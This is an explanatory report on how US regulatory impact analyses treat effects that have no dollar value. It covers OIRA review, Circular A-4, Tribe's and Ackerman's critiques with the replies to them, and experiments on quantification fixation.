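# Unquantified Effects Treated as Zero in Regulatory Analysis

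## How a regulatory analysis is built and where an effect can drop out

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up a policy's gains and losses to society, in money where possible, and comparing them. Governments have used it for dams, roads and vaccines, and since the early 1980s the US government has required it for its most expensive regulations. Some effects of a regulation are hard to price, such as the survival of a marsh, a change in a disease whose frequency nobody has measured, or a loss of privacy. Critics argue that effects without a price are treated as worth nothing, because officials focus on the numbers and overlook the rest. Defenders answer that analysts describe these effects in words and that officials can still give them weight. Knowing how agencies build an analysis, and where an effect can drop out of it, helps in judging between the two positions.

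### Who writes the analysis and who reviews it

A regulatory impact analysis is the official document that sets out a proposed rule's expected effects. In the US, the agency proposing the rule writes the analysis, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates the effects of its own pollution limits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the analysis. Congress created OIRA in 1980 through a law on federal paperwork. President Reagan gave it the job of reviewing rules the next year, a step highly controversial at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*.

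Reagan's executive order barred agencies from regulating unless the benefits outweighed the costs, so far as the law allowed. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in effect and requires only that the benefits "justify" the costs. Agencies must produce a full analysis for rules with effects of $100 million or more a year. PolicyRisk's guide *OMB Circular A-4*, updated in May 2026, still lists that threshold. Independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were not subject to OIRA's review until a presidential order included them in February 2025. Agencies continue to submit rules for review. On 20 August 2026, for example, OIRA received a proposal on fees for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work temporarily in the US. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* marks the proposal as economically significant.

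In the UK the equivalent document is an impact assessment. The department in charge writes it, following the Treasury's *Green Book* on appraisal, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts, has published opinions on the quality of the evidence. The European Commission writes impact assessments for its own major proposals, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the drafts. Both bodies review the analysis but not the policy, whereas OIRA also reviews the rule itself and answers to the president. Benefits also go unpriced outside the US. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, reports that Andrea Renda scored the Commission's first seventy assessments in 2006 and found that only 28 percent gave a money value for any of the benefits.

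### Money, units and words

OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, lays out the work in steps. Analysts describe the need for the rule, define a baseline (the world without it), set a time horizon, choose alternatives and identify the consequences of each. Then they put numbers and prices on the consequences and discount future sums, reducing them because people value money later less than money now. They evaluate the unquantified effects after all this, when they already have a total.

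Analysts can report an effect in three ways. They can monetize it, which includes it in the total. They can give it in physical units, such as tons of a pollutant or cases of a disease, without a price. Or they can only describe it in words. In this report, "unquantified effect" means the third kind, although many authors also use the term for effects that analysts counted but did not price. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2026) for a proposed loosening of emission standards at oil and gas wells has all three. It gives the gain in economic surplus from 2027 to 2050 in dollars, projects the extra emissions over the same years in a separate table, and discusses some provisions only in words.

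Expressing an effect in money can take some ingenuity. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death. Dividing one person's payment by the change in risk ($100 ÷ 0.00001) gives the same $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. This is the money value used for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person. In recent years, US agencies have used figures somewhat above $10 million.

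Compliance costs usually take fewer steps to express in dollars than benefits do. Sinden gives the example of a scrubber, a device that cleans the smoke from a power plant. Scrubbers are sold commercially, so an analyst can ask a seller for the price. To put a dollar value on the harm a scrubber prevents, the analyst has to know how much less pollution leaves the stack, how much less of it people breathe, how many fewer people fall ill, and what avoiding each illness is worth. If the data for any one of these steps do not exist, the effect stays in units or in words. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, one study found dollar values for costs in 71 percent of the analyses of education regulations and for benefits in 4 percent.

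Costs, however, can also be hard to estimate. Sinden concedes that the literature has paid too little attention to this difficulty, and she cites Justice Stephen Breyer's remark that costs include those of technologies nobody has invented yet. A firm may find a cheaper way to comply than anyone foresaw, or it may drop a product whose loss nobody thought to count. A dollar figure can also cover much less of an effect than its label implies. When EPA analysed its rule on cooling water intakes at power plants, it put a dollar value on some of the fish that the rule would save, but critics complained that the figure left out 98 percent of the fish populations in question and the rest of the aquatic ecosystem.

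### A rule that costs $100 million a year

A hypothetical rule costs industry $100 million a year. It prevents four expected deaths, valued at $10 million each, for $40 million in monetized benefits. It also prevents some damage to a river, which nobody has measured. The bottom of the table shows net benefits, meaning monetized benefits minus monetized costs, of minus $60 million.

If the river's unknown value is B million dollars a year, the rule's true effect, in millions of dollars a year, is 40 + B − 100, or B − 60. An official who rejects the rule because the total is minus $60 million is assuming that the river is worth less than $60 million a year, which is a weaker assumption than that it is worth nothing. If the river is worth $20 million a year, rejecting the rule is correct by the standards of cost-benefit analysis, and an official who had considered the river and guessed that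 value would reject the rule without ignoring anything. Only someone who takes minus $60 million to be the rule's whole effect on society has set B at zero.

The level the missing effect has reached also matters. If the effect were 3,000 avoided cases of an illness instead of the river, and analysts could count the cases but not put a dollar value on them, the official would have a much narrower question to answer: whether avoiding one case is worth more than $20,000. The official may well have a view on that. A sentence about "ecological benefits" gives the official far less to go on.

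The same thing happens when the missing entry is a cost. Suppose a different rule has $100 million in monetized benefits and $40 million in compliance costs, but also discourages firms from bringing some useful products to market, and nobody has measured that loss. The reported net benefit is $60 million, and adopting the rule on that basis assumes that the lost products are worth less than $60 million a year. Leaving out a cost therefore favors the rule, just as leaving out a benefit counts against it. The Regulatory Review quotes two law professors, Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who think that missing numbers may be producing too much regulation as well as too little. If benefits are left out more often than costs, the errors will still weigh against regulation on balance.

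Repealing the rule that protects the river turns its costs into savings and its benefits into costs. Repeal saves $100 million a year and gives up the $40 million in avoided deaths, for a reported gain of $60 million. The damage to the river is now an unmeasured cost, and anyone who repeals the rule because of this reported gain is assuming that the damage is less than $60 million. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) accuses the Trump administration's agencies of this type of error, arguing that they seem blind to key benefits of the regulations they are rolling back.

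### Four meanings of "treated as zero"

Critics who complain that agencies treat the river as zero could mean that it has no weight in the arithmetic total, in the official's decision, in a court's review or in public accounts of the rule. The claim about the total is true by construction, because the total includes only effects stated in dollars. Even 3,000 carefully counted cases of illness add nothing to it until somebody puts a price on them. No defender of cost-benefit analysis denies this, but it doesn't show whether the river has weight in the decision, the court's review or the public accounts.

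Officials do not have to follow the total. Executive Order 12866, as quoted in OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), acknowledges that some effects are hard to quantify and asks the agency for a "reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs." An administrator may adopt the rule even though its total is minus $60 million, and explain that the benefit to the river is worth more than that. But The Regulatory Review complains that regulators can treat an effect described in words "as either insignificant or decisive," with no clear guidelines to show an outsider which they did.

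A court that reviews the rule later asks whether the agency obeyed its statute and gave adequate reasons, but does not redo the calculation. A benefit that persuaded the administrator may therefore fail to persuade the judges, who may also fault the agency for overlooking a harm it never put a dollar value on. A newspaper or a minister can still repeat "minus $60 million" without mentioning the river, even when the administrator weighed it and the court approved.

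Even an effect with a dollar value may carry little weight in the decision. Stuart Shapiro, an OIRA analyst from 1998 to 2003, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that when the analysis ran against what the president wanted, the president's preference almost always won. He is one insider and gives no count of cases, but if he is even roughly right, the total has often mattered less than both sides of the dispute suppose.

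Since 2025, agencies have also been subject to a separate regulatory budget that counts costs but not benefits. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January 2025, requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It also capped the combined cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025, net of repeals, at "significantly less than zero." The example rule counts toward this cap as a $100 million cost. Its benefit to the river is left out, and so are the four avoided deaths, even though analysts had given them a dollar value. President Trump's first administration ran a similar cost-only budget from 2017 until President Biden repealed it.

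### What Circular A-4 asks agencies to do

Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance to agencies on how to analyse the effects of rules. In the September 2003 version, OMB asks analysts to price the effects they can, count those they cannot price and describe those they cannot count. If the unpriced effects look important, analysts should carry out a break-even analysis to work out how large an unmeasured effect would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. They should also list the unquantified effects in a table and mark the ones they consider most important. If such an effect sways the choice, the agency should explain why. OMB also warns, in a passage that Sinden quotes, that when important effects have no price, benefit-cost analysis is "less useful, and it can even be misleading." An agency that treats the river as zero because the table has no figure for it therefore departs from the guidance.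 OMB gives less guidance on how much weight the river should get, which it leaves to professional judgment.

The Biden administration set out to replace this text. OMB's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023), published that April, restated the principle that the option with the largest monetized net benefits is not necessarily the best one when important effects are not monetized. Some economists thought the draft went too far. Donald Kenkel welcomed many of the revisions but objected that the draft departed from standard practice in several places, including its treatment of non-monetized effects. The final text was milder on at least one point. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), OMB removed a statement that relying on "a materially incomplete monetized" analysis could mislead, but kept a warning that such an analysis might inadequately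 summarize the net benefits of each option.

In a Federal Register notice that November, OMB (2023) announced that the new Circular superseded the old one. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. Some accounts, such as Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*, date the withdrawal to January. The 2003 version is in force as of December 2026, and its warning about incomplete totals is blunter than the 2023 version's.

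In its October 2025 memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, OIRA reminds agencies that Circular A-4 allows them to consider qualitative effects, and it cites consumers' freedom of choice as a benefit of deregulation that economic estimates may not fully capture. It suggests that a rule on the use of the American flag on wine labels might need no numbers, while a rule on pesticide disposal clearly needs them. OIRA also shortens its usual 90-day review limit to a presumptive 28 days for deregulatory actions, and to 14 days for the repeal of rules that an agency considers unlawful on their face.

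Shapiro reads the memo as an instruction to ignore good analysis when it shows that a repeal is costly, and as a list of benefits that agencies need not quantify. The second charge is a little too strong. OIRA tells agencies to quantify gains in private freedom whenever possible, and not to base a repeal on qualitative grounds alone where numbers are available. But it does invite agencies to give weight to something without a price, as critics of cost-benefit analysis have long asked them to do for rivers. An agency repealing the example rule could describe firms' new freedom alongside its figure of plus $60 million. To make the comparison even, it would also have to describe the damage to the river.

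## The argument that numbers crowd out what cannot be measured, and the replies

The worry is that a figure of minus $60 million will lead an official to overlook unmeasured effects on a river. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor who had studied mathematics, made an early version of this argument about criminal trials in his 1971 article "Trial by Mathematics." He was opposing a proposal by Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, that jurors use Bayes' theorem to combine statistical evidence with the rest of a case. The theorem is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

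Finkelstein and Fairley's example was a man on trial for stabbing his girlfriend to death. Investigators find a palm print like his on the knife, and an expert testifies that one person in a thousand has such a print. Each juror first estimates, from the couple's history of quarrels, the probability that he used the knife. Suppose one juror's estimate is 25 percent. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that a guilty man would certainly leave a print, and that an innocent man's print would match by coincidence one time in a thousand. The revised probability is then 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.001), or 99.7 percent.

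Tribe pointed out that a killer may wear gloves or wipe the handle, and that the real murderer may have planted an innocent man's knife. If a guilty man has a 10 percent chance of leaving no matching print, and an innocent one a 10 percent chance of being framed, the calculation becomes (0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.101) and the probability of guilt falls to 75 percent. Finkelstein and Fairley never argued that the risk of a frame-up was zero. Tribe guessed that they overlooked it because it was awkward to fit into the formula, but leaving it out had the same effect on the result as setting it at zero.

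Tribe called the tendency of numbers to overshadow factors that are hard to quantify the dwarfing of soft variables, and he summarized the attitude behind it as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." In his example, a juror told to consider a possible frame-up would still see a 99.7 percent probability that the defendant used the knife. That figure might also distract jurors from other questions, such as whether the defendant meant to kill, on which it has no bearing. Tribe's strongest claim was that jurors may well make more mistakes when part of the evidence is quantified than when none of it is.

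Tribe cited the economic theory of the second best, which holds that if one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily improve matters. Partial quantification could therefore make verdicts worse, but Tribe had no data on whether it has that effect on jurors. He also confined the claim to trials. In a footnote he allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time could overcome the temptation, a description that seems to fit the EPA better than a jury. And he used a number himself to show that the calculation had left out the possibility of a frame-up. He made up the 10 percent he assigned to it, but it showed how fragile the 99.7 percent was. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who read the argument, pointed this out to him, and Tribe agreed that he objected only to the formal use of mathematics at trial.

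### From juries to regulators

Three years later Tribe turned to environmental law in an article on plastic trees, which Sinden's *Formality and Informality in Cost-Benefit Analysis* lists among the early critiques of the method. The best-known version of the argument as applied to regulation came from Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, in a law review article, *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), and a book, *Priceless* (2004). They complained that agencies too often produce a "complete cost-incomplete benefit" analysis, a phrase quoted in a review of the book by SRIC, an environmental research group in New Mexico.

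In *Priceless Benefits, Costly Mistakes*, Ackerman (2005) writes that EPA recognized that arsenic in drinking water contributes to at least a dozen serious diseases, but had enough data to estimate the number of cases for only two, bladder and lung cancer. The others "were implicitly valued at zero." Ackerman is right that they added nothing to the calculated benefits, but the missing data do not show that officials gave them no weight when setting the limit.

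Ackerman and Heinzerling also made an objection that Tribe's palm print example does not raise. The chance of a frame-up in that example is an ordinary probability that nobody happens to know. Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that human life, health and the natural world are priceless, meaning that money cannot measure their worth, not that their worth is infinite. Their book therefore criticizes agencies both for leaving gaps in the analysis and for filling some of them with monetary values when they should not.

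### The premises and how to test them

The crowding-out argument rests on four premises, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Important effects often lack a number. | Counts, across many agency analyses, of effects left in words, with some sign of how large they are |
| Most of the missing effects are benefits of regulation. | The same counts for costs, and studies of what rules did after they took effect |
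| Readers give an effect more weight when it has a number. | Experiments that give people the same facts, some in figures and some in words |
| Institutions act on the total. | Records of what agencies, White House reviewers and courts do when an important effect lies outside the total |

The importance of an effect is hard to judge when nobody has measured it. Sinden acknowledges this paradox in her own study of EPA analyses, which relies on the agency's description of the benefits it omitted. Stronger evidence comes when researchers later measure one of these effects and check whether including it would have turned a negative total positive.

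The argument can hold even if one of its premises is false. If a department has to adopt whichever option has the highest total, the river gets no weight, even if every official reads words and numbers with perfect fairness. If no rule ties anyone to the total but readers lean toward figures anyway, a tendency close to what psychologists now call quantification fixation, the river still counts for less. Either mechanism is enough to put effects without numbers at a disadvantage. The premise about benefits determines the direction of the resulting bias. If that premise is false, regulation will sometimes be too weak and sometimes too strong, and manufacturers will have as much reason to object as environmentalists.

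Institutions may also act on the total they expect before anyone has calculated it. In Boston Review, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita describes a lamppost effect, in which agencies work on the problems they can quantify even if those are not the most pressing. He quotes Heinzerling, who ran EPA's policy office after writing *Priceless*, as saying that staff begin to wonder whether OMB will allow a rule as soon as they think of it. This is the account of one person, who is a committed critic, but if she is right, a study of published analyses will miss some omissions because the agency never proposed the rules.

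### Why an effect has no number

An effect may lack a number because the data are missing, because nobody agrees on how to price it, or because pricing it seems wrong in principle. Critics and agencies often fail to distinguish between these reasons.

Data can be missing at any step between a pollutant and an illness. Sinden explains that much of the evidence comes from animals or from people exposed to high doses, so analysts have to extrapolate to the low doses that most people receive. The ten arsenic diseases are examples of this problem. Cases of heart disease can be counted in principle, so the remedy for missing data is research or, in the meantime, a range or an expert's estimate.

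Waiting for research is also risky. Sinden notes that data on how badly leaded gasoline harmed children could be collected only after the phase-out of lead was well under way, because falling exposure gave epidemiologists something to compare. If EPA had needed those data first, it might never have acted. Research helps even less with an event that has no past cases, such as an AI catastrophe, and people disagree over whether anyone can defend a probability for one.

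In other cases analysts can count the effect but cannot agree on a price. One common method infers the value of a life from the extra wages people earn for risky work. Ackerman reports that the average male blue-collar worker earns a premium of about 30 cents an hour for risk. That is $600 over a 2,000-hour year, and if the added risk of death is one in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $6 million. Under President Clinton, EPA used $6.1 million. The George W. Bush administration preferred surveys, which gave values as low as $3.7 million, or $2.6 million for people over 70. The change from $6.1 million to $3.7 million cuts the value of the same number of avoided deaths by about two fifths. EPA had no value for non-fatal bladder cancer, so it used one for chronic bronchitis from a shopping-mall survey that was more than a decade old.

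Better valuation studies might solve that problem, as might a comparison that does not convert benefits to dollars, but better toxicology would not have. In *Is It Moral To Create Markets In Human Health And Lives?* (2004), a debate about the book in The Environmental Forum, the economist Maureen Cropper describes the public health practice of dividing a program's cost by the years of healthy life it saves. Officials can rank health programs this way without pricing a life, but they cannot use the method to weigh a year of life against a marsh. For gaps in either the data or the pricing, Cass Sunstein has proposed break-even analysis, and Masur and Posner have proposed rough estimates.

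Neither would satisfy someone who thinks pricing is wrong in principle, however accurate the price. In the same debate, Ackerman imagines a lottery that enslaves a few people to a corporation, on the grounds that preventing every case would cost too much. Nobody would accept an "optimal" number of slaves, he argues, and people have the same kind of right not to die from someone else's pollution. He therefore needs a way to decide without prices. Sinden points to two that US environmental law already contains: standards based on what industry can feasibly do and standards based on what protects health. Ackerman would also let voters or their representatives compare costs and benefits as wholes. For the rule on cooling water at power plants, they would learn how much it added to electric bills and how many million fish it saved, and then choose.

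The slavery comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country can abolish slavery but cannot run an industrial economy without some harmful pollution, so somebody has to decide how much to allow. Ackerman's proposal for the fish also requires counting them. Chen (2018), in *What's in a Number*, separates three steps that the phrase "quantified analysis" blurs together. In his example, a rule on minerals from war zones prevents five rapes a year. An analyst can count the five, price each at $300,000, and add them up to report a benefit of $1.5 million. A reader may find the $300,000 repugnant and still want to know that the rule prevents five rapes. Chen criticizes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson for holding that such facts are best presented qualitatively while leaving it unclear whether she means to reject the count as well as the price. If an agency dropped the count out of respect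 for people who object to the price, officials would have even less information to weigh.

It can be hard to tell which reason applies. Ackerman mentions a study that valued the existence of humpback whales at $18 billion to the US population. He observes that offering someone double the price of a whale-watching ticket gives no offense, but offering $36 billion for the right to kill every humpback does, so the $18 billion cannot be a real price. However, people usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and Sinden notes that surveys almost always measure what they would pay. The $36 billion may therefore offend because it is far too low, in which case the whales have a price and a better survey would help measure it. If any sum would offend, Ackerman is right and a better survey would not help.

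### Does every decision imply a price?

Cropper replies to the book that EPA puts a price on environmental quality whenever it sets a standard, even if nobody writes the price down. The limit of 10 parts per billion for arsenic costs households on small water systems about $350 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that it cuts the chance of a death in the household by one in 100,000 each year. The limit then implies $35 million per death avoided. The household might think that is too much, but it cannot object to a figure nobody has worked out. An agency that declares life priceless and then sets the limit at 10 instead of zero has still decided how much to spend on saving lives, and has hidden that decision.

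Ackerman answers that regulations do not draw on a shared budget. If a rule for river polluters fails a cost-benefit test, the savings go to those firms and do not pay for cleaner farming in another state, so nobody needs to rank rules by their cost per life. But Cropper's households pay their $350 with or without a shared budget, and can still ask what they get for it. The executive order of January 2025 also partly changed the situation by capping the combined cost of new rules, which created the kind of budget Ackerman said did not exist.

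The arithmetic in Cropper's reply is sound, but it produces a limit rather than a price, as it did for the river. It also doesn't prove that anyone thinks of the river in dollars, just as a woman who gives up $500 to keep a promise has not put a price on promises. The reply seriously weakens the view that agencies can avoid pricing by refusing to do it, at least where zero harm is impossible. But it does not refute any of the four premises of the crowding-out argument. Critics could even use the reply themselves, because an official who has to write "we assume the river is worth less than $60 million a year" will find it harder to forget the river.

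### What sways officials when there are no numbers

Sunstein, a law professor who took part in the debate in The Environmental Forum, argues that people exaggerate some hazards and neglect others, and that adding up costs and benefits checks these errors. In his view, a rule that saves 50 lives a year for $10 million should go ahead, while one that saves a single life for $50 million probably should not. James Hammitt, then director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, adds that the method includes the preferences of everyone a rule affects, even people without lobbyists, and so offsets the influence of special interests.

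Both men can accept that readers give numbers extra weight, and would say that this is often useful, because without a figure a frightening story or a rich trade association may sway the official more than the river or the cost would. Tribe claims the opposite about partial quantification. Experiments that show only a preference for numbers over words cannot settle this disagreement. A proper test would compare decisions made with some numbers to decisions made with none, and would need an independent way to tell which were better.

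One of Ackerman's examples shows why such a standard is hard to find. In 2001 diabetes killed 20 times as many Americans as the September 11 attacks did, yet the attacks mattered far more to public policy. He takes this as evidence that the circumstances of a death matter and that analysts should not value all deaths alike. On Sunstein's view of how people judge risk, the same reaction could be the kind of error that numbers are meant to correct. Hammitt, whose position is between theirs, thinks people may reasonably put different values on equal risks of death from breast cancer, plane crashes and scuba diving, and he wants analysts to measure the differences.

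On special interests, Ackerman argues that technical analysis shuts out everyone but specialists and that the political fight continues among rival experts. He cites Sunstein's own finding that, on plausible assumptions, the annual benefits of the arsenic rule could be almost nothing or more than $1 billion. A trade association that can afford a consultant can argue for whichever estimate in that range suits it. Hammitt concedes that for many environmental rules the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. Numbers restrain lobbyists only if the range is narrow enough to rule something out, or if opponents have the expertise to challenge the assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita defends writing the numbers down, arguing in Boston Review that once costs, benefits and values are on paper, the terms of the dispute are clear.

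Defenders sometimes avoid the objection by describing a different method. Sinden finds that critics tend to attack the fully priced version of cost-benefit analysis, while supporters describe something like the list of pros and cons that Benjamin Franklin recommended to a friend in 1772. Such a list has no total that could crowd out unmeasured effects. But listing "terrorism" does nothing to correct an exaggerated fear of it, so a supporter who relies on the list to answer Tribe gives up most of what Sunstein values in the numbers.

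### Costs that nobody measures

A more direct challenge to the premise that most missing effects are benefits is that costs can also be hard to measure. If a drug company drops a promising compound because testing has become too expensive, patients don't know what they have lost, and no bill records the loss. If a safety standard removes a cheap model from the shops, the loss may be a small annoyance for each of several million buyers. Lost innovation and lost choice are as hard to price as a river. Chen reports that critics of cost-benefit analysis in finance consider the effects of financial rules hopelessly hard to foresee, an objection that applies to costs as well as benefits. The premise could therefore be true of pollution rules but not of financial rules.

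Omitting unmeasured effects biases an analysis against a rule only if the rule's unmeasured benefits are worth more than its unmeasured costs, so a count of the omissions cannot by itself establish that bias. For example, an analysis might list six unmeasured benefits and one unmeasured cost that outweighs all six combined.

One reply is that regulation also has unmeasured costs, such as the loss to a maker whose product never reaches the market. This weakens the charge that omitting unmeasured benefits, such as those to people who fish in a river, biases the analysis against regulation, at least until someone compares the sizes of the omissions on each side. It doesn't rebut the claim that unmeasured effects get too little weight, since the total leaves out both kinds.

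### A benefit that could justify anything

If an official may adopt a rule with a total of minus $60 million because the river is worth more than that, another official may adopt one at minus $600 million for the same reason. With no limit on the river's value, any rule can be justified this way. So can any repeal, if the agency may weigh an unmeasured gain in freedom against the lives that would be lost. This objection concerns the premise that institutions act on the total. Those who raise it think institutions should, because otherwise nothing would stop them from approving whatever they liked. Even if all four premises were true, the objection would still be a reason to distrust the proposed remedy.

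This objection is overstated for many effects, because the range of believable values is limited. The 3,000 avoided cases of illness from the earlier example could make up a shortfall of $600 million only if each case were worth $200,000, and most people could judge whether that was absurd for the illness in question. An agency's other decisions can also limit the values it uses. Chen describes a "rationalizing" form of cost-benefit analysis, in which the agency shows that some set of values, meeting certain conditions, makes its rule the best option. The values do not have to come from markets or surveys. If consistency is among the conditions, an agency that claims $60 million a year for one river will have trouble refusing to spend $5 million on a similar one.

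The objection is strongest for effects such as dignity or national security, where there may be nothing to count, no earlier decision to compare with and no agreed upper limit.

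## Experiments and interviews: how people weigh what has no number

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested whether readers give an effect more weight when it has a number. They ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In 20 of them, people tended to favor whichever option was better on the attribute shown as a number, a tendency the researchers call quantification fixation. The other experiment tested a possible explanation.

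### Hotels, employees and charities

In the simplest experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Milton had three stars and cost $100 a night, while Hotel Luxe had five stars and cost $400. A random half of the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. Both groups knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one to five, so those who saw cash symbols could work out that each stood for $100. In the first group, 51.6 percent chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0 percent in the second.

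The gap between one cash symbol and four may still feel smaller than the gap between $100 and $400, so the researchers tried other formats, including letter grades set against percentages, partly filled bars, and verbal descriptions with a key that gave the score for each. The table gives the share of people who chose the same option under the two conditions.

| Option chosen | Participants | When the number was on its stronger attribute | When the number was on its weaker attribute |
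|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer, better-rated hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Better-connected conference site | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker with the better math score | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Same charity, national US sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% |
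| Park with the greater community benefit | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% |

The experiment on promoting an employee had two further groups of about 500 people each. Participants chose between two software engineers. The first had a 95 percent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 percent chance of staying with the firm. The second's chances were 80 percent and 90 percent. The instructions defined the verbal versions, so participants knew, for instance, that "almost certain" meant 95 percent. When both attributes were in numbers, 27.9 percent chose the first engineer. When both were in words, 32.7 percent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Giving a number only for advancement raised the share to 44.2 percent, and giving one only for retention lowered it to 21.8 percent.

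This experiment comes close to testing Tribe's claim about partial quantification because it compares choices made with some numbers to choices made with none. Putting a number on one attribute moved the result about 11 points from the all-words baseline, toward the candidate the number favored, while putting numbers on both attributes made little difference. But Tribe claimed that partial quantification makes decisions worse, and the experiment can't show that because nobody can say which of the two hypothetical engineers deserved the promotion.

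The hiring experiment did have a right answer. Each participant hired one of two real workers and earned five cents for every trivia question that the worker had answered correctly. Participants saw how the workers had scored in a math game and in a game about judging angles, with one score shown as a number and the other as a bar. The math score was the better guide to trivia performance. Participants were drawn to the score shown as a number, so they earned more when it was the math score (28 cents on average) than when it was the angles score (26 cents). Similarly, fixating on the effects of a regulation that are easiest to price does little harm if they are also the most important, and in that case Sunstein's confidence in numbers is reasonable. Tribe's worry is reasonable if other effects matter more. The experiment had no group that saw both scores without numbers, so it doesn't show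 whether one number was better than none.

Real donations produced the same pattern. Participants decided which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar, and in the national sample the format of the scores shifted the choice by 30 points, the largest effect in the table. The researchers also ran Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to vote on a $1,000 donation. They wanted 1,000 voters and got 236. The gap was about 13 points in the expected direction, but with so few voters it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

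### Why a number gets extra weight

Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easier to compare. Anyone can subtract 80 from 95, but a reader who sees "very good chance" and "almost certain" has to decide how far apart they are. People then rely more on the attribute they can easily compare.

The researchers tested whether this effect depends on how easy the numbers are to use. Participants imagined helping to choose which of two parks a city should build, one with a greater benefit to the community and the other more efficient. Some saw round scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, and others saw the same fractions written as 51/68 and 23/92. With the round scores, people chose the high-benefit park more often when benefit was given as a number, as usual. With the awkward ones, 72.7 percent chose that park when benefit was given as a number and 78.4 percent when efficiency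 was. The researchers describe this as a weakening of the effect, although on these figures it slightly reversed. Either way, the effect depended on the numbers being easy to use, as a dollar total at the foot of a table is.

In the national sample, the effect of the format also grew by about ten percentage points for each extra point on a six-point scale of how comfortable people said they were with numbers. Their scores on a short test of numerical skill made no clear difference. Economists and budget officials are presumably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so they could be more prone to fixation, though their training may teach them to ask what a table leaves out. The experiments cannot settle this because the participants were mostly lay people.

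Another possible explanation is that people take a number as a sign that the attribute matters, since somebody bothered to measure it. To test this, the researchers asked 500 people whether cost or travel time was more important in choosing between restaurants. Cost was chosen by 72.4 percent of people when it was the attribute given as a number, and by 76.4 percent when travel time was. If numbers signaled importance, more people should have chosen cost when it was the one with a number. In a separate experiment, the same change of format had shifted people's choice of restaurant by about 26 percentage points, so beliefs about importance can hardly be the cause.

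Readers of a regulatory impact analysis have more reason than diners to draw such an inference. EPA has specialists and often years to work with, so a reader who sees that it left the damage to a river unmeasured may conclude that the agency expected the damage to be small. That conclusion will often be wrong, because the data may not exist. This mistake is different from quantification fixation and could add to it.

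The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* report tests of several other explanations for the effect. People remembered attributes shown as numbers slightly better (93.3 percent accuracy against 91.7), but this did not account for their choices. The effect persisted when people had to wait ten seconds before choosing, and when the number was a range, such as a meal costing $25 to $45 instead of $35. Agencies that replace a single estimate with a range make their uncertainty clearer, but they probably do not lead readers to give more weight to the effects described only in words.

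### From hotel bookings to regulations

None of these experiments shows people ignoring an effect completely. A third of those who saw hotel prices in dollars and ratings only as stars still chose to pay four times as much for a better rating. They would have had no reason to do so if they had ignored the stars. "Underweighted" therefore describes how readers think more accurately than "treated as zero", which is too strong.

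The problem could be worse in regulatory analyses than in the experiments. Every phrase and picture in the experiments conveyed a magnitude, and participants could often look up the exact equivalent. The phrase "ecological benefits" conveys no magnitude, and giving less weight to an effect of unknown size is not obviously an error. The experiments isolate the part of the problem that comes from format, which an agency could reduce by describing effects more precisely, but they provide little evidence about the part that comes from not knowing an effect's size.

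Officials also tend to consider one proposed rule at a time instead of two side by side. In a version of the hotel experiment that showed each person a single hotel, 72.4 percent were willing to book Hotel Luxe when its rating was given as a number, and 40.2 percent when its price was instead. The effect can therefore appear without a direct comparison, though the format made no reliable difference for Hotel Milton.

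### Prices on lives and stories about victims

Chang and colleagues suspect that the effect may disappear or reverse where numbers feel distasteful, as they might in moral decisions. Regulation often involves such decisions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and others have found that people often react with outrage when someone weighs lives against money, which suggests that an argument stated in money could put the public off.

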